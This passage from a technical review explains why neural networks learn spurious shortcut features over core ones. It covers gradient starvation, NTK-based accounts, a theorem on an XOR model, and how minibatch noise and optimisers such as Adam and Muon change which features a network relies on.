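The assumptions behind these results rule out most real data, but larger networks trained on photographs also seem to learn simple functions before complex ones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the first epochs, a linear classifier could account very well for what a deep network had learned. The network later learned more complex functions and kept the linear part.

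We can also describe the same progression using the statistics of the data. A linear classifier uses how each pixel varies with the label and how pairs of pixels vary together. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that distinguishing classes of natural images requires higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels. If networks learn lower-order statistics first, they will learn a shortcut such as overall brightness well before they learn any shapes.

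However, learning a shortcut faster does not by itself make it permanent. In the linear network, the weak mode is also fully learned if training continues, because each mode accounts for a part of the target that the other cannot. A shortcut and a core feature, in contrast, usually account for the same labels.

### Competition for the gradient

Classifiers mostly train on the logistic loss or its extension to many classes. Give the two classes the labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the network's output, whose sign is its answer. The margin $m=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example, and its slope with respect to the margin, are

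$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Every weight's gradient on that example contains the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the shortcut alone has raised the margin to 5, the example pushes the network towards the core feature about 75 times less strongly than at the start. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this loss of signal "gradient starvation". The factor never reaches zero, so the network can keep learning the core feature, but ever more slowly.

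Squared error has a similar effect when two features explain the same labels, because a feature that fits the labels leaves no error for the other to reduce. This did not happen with the two modes of the linear network because they fit separate parts of the target.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved a bound. Suppose that every example of a class contains feature A, that a fraction $q$ of them also contains feature B, and that neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Shown an input that contains only B, the network then gives the class a probability of at most

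$$\frac{1}{1+\big(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\big)^{q}}$$

When B occurs in a tenth of the examples and the network is 99.99% sure of every example, the bound is 72%. When B occurs in one example in a hundred, the bound is 52%, barely better than chance, even though B always indicates the class correctly. The proof shows that rarity alone would produce these figures, since the bound is what B would reach if its weight grew exactly $q$ times as fast as A's. Starvation can only lower the result further, because the examples that contain B already have the largest margins, built up by A and B together.

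A standard network trained on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats classified every similarly altered test picture correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. It had clearly learned to use brightness and nothing else. The experiment does not establish that gradient starvation was the reason, because brightness is also a much simpler feature than whiskers or ears.

Pezeshki and colleagues came closer to isolating the mechanism in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), using points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, opening a gap of 0.1 between the classes so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them. The network now used only that coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different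 architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary. Penalising the size of the network's outputs did restore it, as one would expect if the cause were margins so large that they shut off the gradient.

Their theorem concerns very wide networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on the weights throughout training. They measure a feature's strength in the untrained network, and say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples. Because the definition compares networks after training, the theorem describes the result of starvation but not how the gradient shrinks during training.

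### Dominance without large margins

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that limiting large margins would not solve the problem, because they are only part of it. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table showing, for every pair of examples, how much a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set, and Lim and colleagues treat these patterns as the network's features. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}$, where $\kappa_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

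For a linear network and data that falls into clusters, they show that large eigenvalues belong to directions that point towards large clusters. In a biased dataset, the largest clusters are the examples that share the shortcut. The advantage also outlasts training. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the best squared-error solution gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

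$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $v$ the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, one with 45% of the data and one with 5%. With $v=0.5$ their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With $v=0.001$ they are 0.998 and 0.98, almost the same. So the majority's feature dominates the finished network only when the examples within each cluster differ appreciably from one another, as real examples do.

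Penalising large outputs can weaken a shortcut without removing it. As the penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features under the logistic loss approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the shortcut.

The evidence from real images is less convincing. Lim and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images and trained it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The labels the network actually followed matched the top eigenvectors better than the true labels did. But the researchers had identified those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result shows that the kernel can describe a shortcut after the fact, and is weaker evidence that it could have predicted one.

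### Changing the rival

Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested competition more directly in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* by keeping the core feature fixed and changing the spurious one. They stacked two small pictures, both of which predicted the label perfectly in training, and called the bottom one core and the top one spurious. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the earliest layer at which a simple classifier gives the same answer as the classifiers at every later layer. After training a ResNet-18 on the pairs, they blanked out the top picture and measured accuracy.

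| Spurious feature (depth) | Core feature (depth) | Accuracy on the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
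| White corner patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network learned to recognise clothing when the spurious feature was a photograph, but only guessed when it was a digit. Spurious features that were harder to learn than the core feature barely reduced accuracy. The corner patch was an exception to this pattern, because accuracy with it had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points over four runs.

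All these features predicted the training labels perfectly, but real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples, and the gradients from those examples stay large. At a margin of −5, the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.993, about 148 times its value at +5. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on strongly imbalanced data, the examples that contradicted the shortcut produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as those that agreed with it. Even so, some one-layer networks kept relying on the shortcut, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions throughout training.

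### A theorem about a shortcut and a harder signal

Whether a few counterexamples are enough for the network to learn the core feature depends on how many there are. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) works this out for a case simple enough to allow a proof about all of training.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they agree. This XOR rule is the core feature, and a linear classifier cannot compute it. The shortcut is the third number, which equals $y$ in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority group) and $-y$ in the remaining fraction $\lambda$ (the minority group). The other $d-3$ numbers are random.

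The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and both layers are trained on the logistic loss. Each step uses a fresh minibatch, large enough that the average gradient determines the result. Each hidden neuron has an output weight $a$, a weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the shortcut, and a weight component $w_{\text{sig}}$ in the direction that helps with XOR.

Random initialization gives some neurons shortcut and output weights of opposite signs, so their contribution to the network's output opposes the shortcut. Training begins with a very short phase of about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, and by the end of it the two signs agree in every neuron.

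For the next $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps or so, the shortcut weight grows exponentially:

$$\big|w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)}\big|-\big|w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\big|\asymp\eta\Big(\big|w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\big|+\theta\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the scale of the initial weights, and $\asymp$ means equal up to a constant factor. The XOR component can also grow in proportion to its size, but its additive term is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nothing suppresses the XOR component yet, but the shortcut has a large head start, and by the end of this phase the network's answer on typical inputs is just $x_3$.

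Starvation takes over for most of the remaining run. Let $\gamma$ be the average size of the margins, which are close to $+\gamma$ on the majority and $-\gamma$ on the minority. The shortcut weight now follows

$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)}-w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\asymp\eta\,w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\Big(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\Big)$$

The shortcut component grows more slowly as $\gamma$ rises, but it keeps growing as long as $\lambda$ is small enough. The growth of the XOR component shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$, so the network learns less about the real rule when the shortcut works better on the majority.

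The theorem gives the state of the network after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, for a large constant $C$,

$$\text{accuracy on the majority}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{accuracy on the minority}\le d^{-C}$$

As $d$ grows, the network becomes right on nearly every example that agrees with the shortcut and wrong on nearly every one that contradicts it. Without the shortcut, the same number of training examples, up to slowly growing factors, would have been enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR. Almost every random choice of initial weights and minibatches leads to the same shortcut.

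The result assumes a small learning rate, small initial weights, a fairly wide hidden layer, and far more than $d\log^6(d)/\theta^2$ examples in each minibatch. The most restrictive condition is that $\lambda$ be much smaller than $1/\log d$, which means the minority's share of the data must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training and does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

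### When the shortcut keeps failing on a fixed share of examples

If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the shortcut's growth has a stopping point. The bracket in the last equation reaches zero when the margin is

$$\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

At that margin, the small gradients from the many examples that the shortcut gets right exactly balance the large gradients from the few that it gets wrong. Both groups still push the network towards XOR, because XOR is correct for every example.

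LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solve an idealised version with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the XOR component grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$ and overtakes the shortcut after a time

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_{\text{sig}}(0)\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}$$

With a starting value of $w_{\text{sig}}(0)=0.01$, the formula gives these times:

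| Minority share $\lambda$ | Margin where the shortcut settles, $\gamma^*$ | Time until XOR overtakes it, $\tau^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

Cutting the minority from 10% to 0.1% of the data makes the wait about 32 times longer, though the figures are useful only relative to one another. In a simulated network with ten neurons and $d=100$, the XOR feature stayed heavily suppressed throughout the run shown when the minority was 10% of the data. At larger values of $\lambda$, several neurons learned the XOR feature around step 500, and in wider networks both groups eventually reached perfect accuracy.

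Even then, the networks retained the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, with little overlap. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had found the same division, and that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature for longer.

In this model, the outcome depends very little on chance and mostly on two things a practitioner can change: how many training examples contradict the shortcut and how long training lasts.

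### Whether the losing feature is absent or unused

A network may still represent a feature it does not use. Retraining only the last layer can recover such a feature only if the earlier layers still represent it.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) introduced the standard test case, MNIST–CIFAR. Each image joins a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. In training, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to classify the image. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks, then tested them by randomising one half of each test image at a time. All four relied exclusively on the digit. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 replication, accuracy fell to about 48% with random digits and stayed at about 99.9% with random photographs.

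On artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, Shah and colleagues found that a wide network still used only the simple one. Networks can learn the photographs when the digit alone doesn't determine the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which the digit narrows the label down to a group and the photograph determines the label within that group. Networks trained on this variant used both.

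These tests examine only outputs, so they cannot show whether the network still represents the photograph internally. Yunis (2026) looked inside the network in a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, by training small four-layer networks on MNIST–CIFAR in successive rounds. The first round was ordinary training, and each later round barred a new network from using the weight directions that earlier networks had relied on most. In the early rounds, swapping the digits while keeping the labels produced errors on nearly every image, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. By the late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 60% of images.

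Yunis then trained a probe, a separate classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to tell cars from trucks. Using the middle layers of five networks together, the probe was right 65.1% of the time for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. So the networks contained information about the photograph even when their answers did not depend on it. Between early and late rounds, the networks went from using the photograph almost not at all to using it a great deal, while the probe's accuracy rose by about four points, roughly the margin of error on the later figure.

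That is weaker evidence for a learned feature than it may appear. The thesis notes that the probe is nearly as large as the original network, so the probe may have done much of the learning. In an earlier control experiment, reported in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on the digits alone, then retrained its last layer on the combined images. It could tell the photographs apart 61.4% of the time, and a network trained on both halves with perfectly correlated labels did about equally well. The networks and methods differ between the two studies, but most of what the probe recovered could be information that any image network passes along, even if it has learned nothing about cars and trucks.

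How much of this information survives depends on the layer and on how the network was trained. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) found that a probe could partly recover the photograph's class from the earlier layers of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but less well from later ones. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise reports that networks encode the spurious feature mostly in their earlier parts and lose the core feature mostly in their later parts, though neither happens in any single layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that networks trained with regularisation, which penalises large weights, lost the random features they started with, while unregularised networks kept them and the simple feature's influence in the last layer grew much larger.

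A failed readout does not prove that a feature is gone, either. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a small network's output detected a suppressed feature no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. Restoring a single saved bias, a constant added inside the network, brought the AUC up to 0.95. In a deeper network, the AUC was only 0.54 after the same repair, compared with 0.79 before the suppression.

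Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on images where the digit was an imperfect shortcut, matching the label 99% or 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer recovered the photograph's class better for these networks than for the network trained on digits alone. So even with only 1% counterexamples, the networks had learned something about the photographs, though they still relied mainly on the digits.

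## What minibatch noise and the optimiser change

Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of zeros and ones showed that gradient descent can learn a shortcut without minibatch noise. Noise could still change which feature a network comes to rely on, for example by moving the weights from a path that leads to one feature to a path that leads to another.

### The size and shape of the noise

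Suppose each minibatch contains $b$ examples drawn at random from a large dataset. The noise $\xi_t$ then averages zero, and its covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\xi_t)\approx\frac{\Sigma(\theta_t)}{b}$$

where the matrix $\Sigma(\theta)$ describes how the gradients of single examples vary around their average. The noise is large for weights on which different examples have very different gradients, and absent for weights on which they all have the same one.

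Each step multiplies the gradient noise by $\eta$, which adds a variance of $\eta^2\Sigma/b$ to the weights. Halving the learning rate cuts this to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps to get as far, so the total variance only halves. This is why the effects of noise usually depend on $\eta/b$ and not on the batch size alone.

Corlouer and colleagues calculated the noise for deep linear networks. In a two-layer network with exact labels, the variance added to a mode of strength $s$, when the network has learned an amount $w$ of it, is proportional to

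$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,w^2(s-w)^2$$

The fluctuations are tiny when the network has just begun to learn the mode, largest when the mode is half learned, and zero once it is fully learned. This noise slowed the learning of each mode without changing the order, and with exact labels SGD reached the same solution as full gradient descent. With noisy labels, the strength of each mode kept fluctuating around a value close to its target. The calculation assumes fresh examples at every step, balanced layers and modes that do not mix, but the same pattern appeared in simulations that only roughly met the last two conditions.

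### Training that sees each example once

One-pass training also provides fresh examples at every step, and large language models mostly train this way. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether noise matters in this setting for much larger, nonlinear networks in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text. They also trained ConvNext-T, a newer image network, on ImageNet, which is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated one with ten epochs of randomly altered pictures.

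In all three cases, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. This might be because the noisier, small-batch runs moved toward different, worse functions, a possibility Vyas and colleagues call a "fork in the road". Or, under the "golden path" hypothesis, all the runs might have followed the path that full gradient descent takes through the possible functions, with more noise in the small-batch runs.

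To tell these apart, the researchers changed the batch size in the middle of a run. They trained GPT-2-small on batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost exactly the curve of a model trained on batches of 512 from the start, shifted to the right. The noisy phase had delayed training but had not led to a different curve. For ResNet-18, the curves matched without any shift. When the researchers switched from large batches to small ones instead, the loss jumped up and then followed the small-batch curve.

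Two models can have the same loss and still give different answers, so the researchers also compared predictions. For a given input, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that two models assign to answer $k$. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

which is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they never put any probability on the same answer. Vyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on batches of 32 for 1,500 steps and then on batches of 512. They compared it, at equal loss, with a network trained on batches of 512 throughout. The average distance between the two was nearly the same as the distance between two networks that had both used batches of 512 but started from different random weights. A network that stayed on batches of 32 was further away. The language model showed the same pattern.

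This is good evidence that noise in one-pass training does not lead networks to very different functions, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts. The comparison used in-distribution test data, on which a network that tells stars from moons by location and one that uses shape would have zero distance between them. The effect of noise was also measured against the difference between two random starts, so the result shows that noise changes the function no more than a new seed does, which is a small change only if seeds matter little. The least noisy runs still used minibatches of 512 or more, so the claim about full gradient descent is an extrapolation.

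Vyas and colleagues can prove the hypothesis for a simple bowl-shaped loss, $L(w)=w^\top Hw$. The gradient of this loss is linear in the weights, so the average of many noisy runs follows the same path as a noiseless run. Noise only scatters the runs around that path and raises their expected loss. In a neural network the gradient is not linear in the weights, so noise that averages to zero can still push the weights in a consistent direction. Vyas and colleagues accept that the hypothesis fails for some toy problems, for the individual weights (units can swap roles without changing the function), and above all for training that repeats its data.

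### Training that repeats its examples

When Vyas and colleagues trained the same kinds of network repeatedly on small subsets, such as 50,000 of the five million pictures, the large-batch runs were ahead at first but then levelled off, and the small-batch runs overtook them. A network trained repeatedly on a limited dataset can often fit all of it in many ways, and the noise then influences which fit it ends up with.

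Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, found that batch size affects how a network's first layer treats irrelevant inputs. They trained networks on functions that depended on only some of the inputs, such as the sine of the sum of the first few. Full-batch descent and minibatch SGD reached a similar loss, but SGD with small batches shrank the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs to nearly zero. Full-batch descent left many of these weights in place and cancelled their effect in later layers. It removed them from the first layer only when the researchers added an explicit penalty on large weights.

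The reason comes down to arithmetic. Suppose the full gradient would shrink an unneeded weight by 20% per step, so that two steps leave $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of it. If one minibatch shrinks it by 30% and the next by 10%, the average is still 20%, but the two steps leave $0.7\times0.9=63\%$. Varying the rate around its average always leaves a smaller product. For a linear network, Beneventano and colleagues show that a step multiplies a first-layer weight on irrelevant input $x_j$, on average, by

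$$1-\eta\,a\,\overline{x_j^2}\quad\text{(full batch)},\qquad 1-\eta\,a\,\overline{x_j^2}-\frac{\eta^2}{2b}\,a^2c^2\quad\text{(minibatch)}$$

Here $\overline{x_j^2}$ is the average square of the input, $a$ measures how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron, and $c$ depends on how much the input varies. The extra shrinkage per unit of learning rate is proportional to $\eta/b$. Full-batch descent stalls because $a$ can reach zero before the neuron's incoming weights do. The later layers then no longer respond to the neuron, and nothing shrinks those weights any further.

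SGD removes irrelevant weights mostly late in training. During the first $1/\eta$ steps or so, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the loss falls and the network learns the function. SGD then oscillates among solutions that fit about equally well, which shrinks the irrelevant weights. This requires label noise or an imperfect model to keep the gradients of individual examples from vanishing. In networks with ReLU units, some irrelevant weights can grow instead, and only weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, guarantees that they disappear.

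This cleaning-up does not protect against shortcuts, however. In the theory, an input is irrelevant if it is uncorrelated with the label in the training data. A shortcut is strongly correlated with the label there, so the theory gives no reason to expect noise to remove it.

Noise also biases training towards solutions that use few inputs. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proved this for a model that predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, where each effective weight is a difference of two squares, $\beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$. Training adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$, which all start at the same value $\alpha$, so every $\beta_i$ starts at zero. In the experiments, the model had 100 inputs, of which 5 determined the output, and was trained on only 40 examples, so infinitely many choices of $\beta$ fit the data exactly.

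Earlier work had established which of these gradient descent finds. From a small $\alpha$, it finds a solution with a small sum of absolute weights $\sum|\beta_i|$, which tends to rely on a few inputs. From a large $\alpha$, it finds one with a small sum of squares $\sum\beta_i^2$, which spreads the weight over many. Pesme and colleagues show that SGD ends up where gradient descent would have ended from a smaller starting value:

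$$\alpha_{i,\infty}=\alpha\,\exp\!\Big(-2\eta\,\overline{x_i^2}\int_0^\infty L(\beta_s)\,ds\Big)$$

The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run, so a slower fall in loss gives a smaller effective starting scale and a sparser solution. If the exponent is −2.3, for instance, SGD behaves as if training had begun at a tenth of the actual scale. To check this, the researchers ran SGD, computed $\alpha_\infty$ from its losses, and ran noiseless gradient descent from that starting point, which reached nearly the same solution as SGD.

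The proof also requires noise that stays within the directions the training examples span, as minibatch noise does. Equal noise in every direction would not give the same result. Adding random errors to the labels during training strengthens the effect, as long as training still converges. The proof covers only small learning rates and a model that is linear in its inputs.

Chance affects how strong this preference for few inputs is, but not its direction. Two SGD runs accumulated different total losses and so reached slightly different solutions. Both were better than the solution gradient descent found, because the true rule used few inputs. If a single input carried a shortcut and the core feature was spread over many, the same preference could favour the shortcut.

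*Learning the identity* (2026) gives another case in which noise selects a solution that can be calculated beforehand. Two layers can split one function between them in many ways, and SGD with noisy labels settled close to the predicted split. Across nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with ten runs each, the average error against that prediction was between 0.5% and 4.8%. An alternative split used for comparison was off by 58.5%. Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduced the fluctuations around the prediction. All the splits compute the same function, though, so the noise is not yet choosing between features.

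### Replacing the noise with a penalty

If noise has a predictable average effect, it should be possible to get that effect without the noise. Earlier derivations had found that an epoch of SGD with small steps approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss,

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\overline{\lVert g_B\rVert^2},\qquad \overline{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}=\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\overline{\lVert\xi_B\rVert^2}$$

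where $g_B$ and $\xi_B$ are the gradient and the noise of minibatch $B$, and the bars denote averages over all the minibatches. Full-batch descent has only the $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ part of the penalty. The noise adds the rest, which favours weights at which every minibatch, and not just the whole dataset, has a small gradient.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues added this penalty explicitly and trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. They made the changes one after another.

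| Training | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, more epochs, slower learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with the penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

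About 18 of the 20 points between SGD and the first full-batch run disappeared before the penalty was added. Full-batch training had done badly mainly because it took few steps and those steps were unstable. The penalty accounted for most of the remaining two points. Adding it to ordinary SGD brought no significant gain, which is what we would expect if SGD already had the penalty's effect.

These runs still involved randomly cropping and flipping the pictures. To remove that randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of each picture in advance and trained on this fixed set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% with no randomness after the initial weights, against 95.20% for SGD on the same pictures. Adding random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap with SGD. Additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

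Training this way is impractical because each of the 3,000 steps requires a pass through all the data. Equal accuracy on ordinary test images also does not prove that the two procedures produced the same features. But the experiment shows that the accuracy benefit of noise does not require randomness. A practitioner can get it by adding a term to the loss, and can make that term stronger or weaker.

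### What Adam does to the gradient

Changing the update rule has a more visible effect on features. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, of its recent gradients, and $v$, of their squares. It then takes the step

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

If a weight's gradient stays at a constant value $g$, then $m=g$ and $\sqrt v=|g|$, so Adam's step has size $\eta$ whatever the size of $g$. If the gradient is 1 for a weight on an easy feature and 0.01 for a weight on a hard one, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally far. Minibatch noise weakens this effect because it increases $v$ but not $m$, so Adam takes smaller steps on weights with erratic gradients. Adam should still reduce the head start of easy features and counteract gradient starvation.

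Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, confirmed this in an exactly solvable case. One class of points formed a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. A two-layer ReLU network learned the straight line when trained by gradient descent, but a bent boundary when trained with a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Both proofs use the exact average gradient over the distribution, so the difference comes from the rescaling and not from noise. In an experiment with 5,000 examples, full Adam improved accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

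The gap was much larger when the easy feature was a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues put a small coloured patch in the corner of handwritten digits, red for the digit 0 and green for the digits 1 and 2, and trained a two-layer network to tell the two groups apart. They then swapped the colours, so a network that used only the patch would get every picture wrong. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and the one trained with Adam got 86%. Both networks therefore made considerable use of the digits, but the SGD network depended more on the patch. Its answers also matched those of a purely linear classifier 95.5% of the time, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

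Both optimisers performed poorly on MNIST–CIFAR pictures in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always matched it. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and photograph.

| Test on MNIST–CIFAR | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Original pictures, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

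Adam improved every figure, and the last row suggests that the networks trained with it also represented the photographs better. But a network that classifies 14% of its worst group correctly still follows the shortcut most of the time. Adam also did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The researchers do not conclude that Adam is always preferable, since simple features can work well on data like the training data.

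### What Muon does, and when it helps

Muon, a newer optimiser whose users include the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4, rescales whole patterns of weights. It arranges the gradient of each layer, averaged over recent steps, as a matrix $G$ and splits it into patterns, each of which links a combination of the layer's inputs to a combination of its outputs. In symbols, $G=USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths of the patterns. Muon sets every nonzero strength to 1 and takes the step

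$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$$

If one pattern in the gradient has a strength of 10 and another has a strength of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the stronger one. Muon moves them equally far along both, though in practice it uses a fast approximation to this.

In a two-layer linear network, a simplified Muon removes the order of learning that gradient descent imposes. It learns all modes at the same speed, so weaker modes, which have less far to grow, finish sooner. The time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt s$. With modes of strength 3 and 1, the weak one takes about 58% as long as the strong one.

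Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that whether Muon helps against shortcuts depends on how strong the shortcut is. Earlier work had suggested that it does help. They added a single bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the label, so that either the digit or the pixel was enough to classify the image. They trained a convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with a misleading one.

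On the same data, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for a long stretch before it began to use the pixel, while the network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier. When the digit and pixel conflicted at the end of training, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. A single pixel is a weak pattern compared with a whole digit, so SGD's bias toward strong patterns favoured the digit, which was the core feature.

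The researchers then made the pixel brighter. Above a certain intensity, the ranking reversed, and the network trained with Muon reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel. The pixel had become the stronger pattern, so SGD's bias towards the stronger pattern now favoured the shortcut, while the network trained with Muon still learned both features. This probably also explains why Vasudeva and colleagues found SGD worse with a coloured patch, which covers four pixels and is the same for every image in a class. The comparison used each network's peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, and someone without such test images would not know when to stop training to reach that peak.

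An optimiser that learns every pattern at once can also miss what the patterns have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven sources of input, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs, and trained it on only some of the input-output pairings. The network trained with SGD learned a shared internal code and was right on pairings it had never seen, while the one trained with simplified Muon failed on them. Both networks fitted the training pairings perfectly, so more data from those pairings would not have helped.

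The choice of optimiser changes which features a network uses, and theory can partly predict the direction of the change. But to choose between optimisers, a practitioner needs to know whether the shortcut or the core feature is the stronger pattern in the data.

### How long the initial scale matters

The optimiser also determines how much a trained network depends on its initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random initial weights of a nine-layer ResNet by 25 factors between 0.1 and 2.5, and trained ten networks at each scale on CIFAR-10. They define the network's memory of its initialisation as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

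With plain SGD, batches of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy was 85.0% for the smallest initial weights and 58.6% for the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. All these networks had fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples, so the difference did not show in their training accuracy. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon. Large initial weights also led to large final weights with SGD, while the other optimisers brought the weights to similar sizes from every start.

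Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left SGD's spread almost unchanged. Das and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much the noise and finite size of the steps have acted on the weights over $K$ steps:

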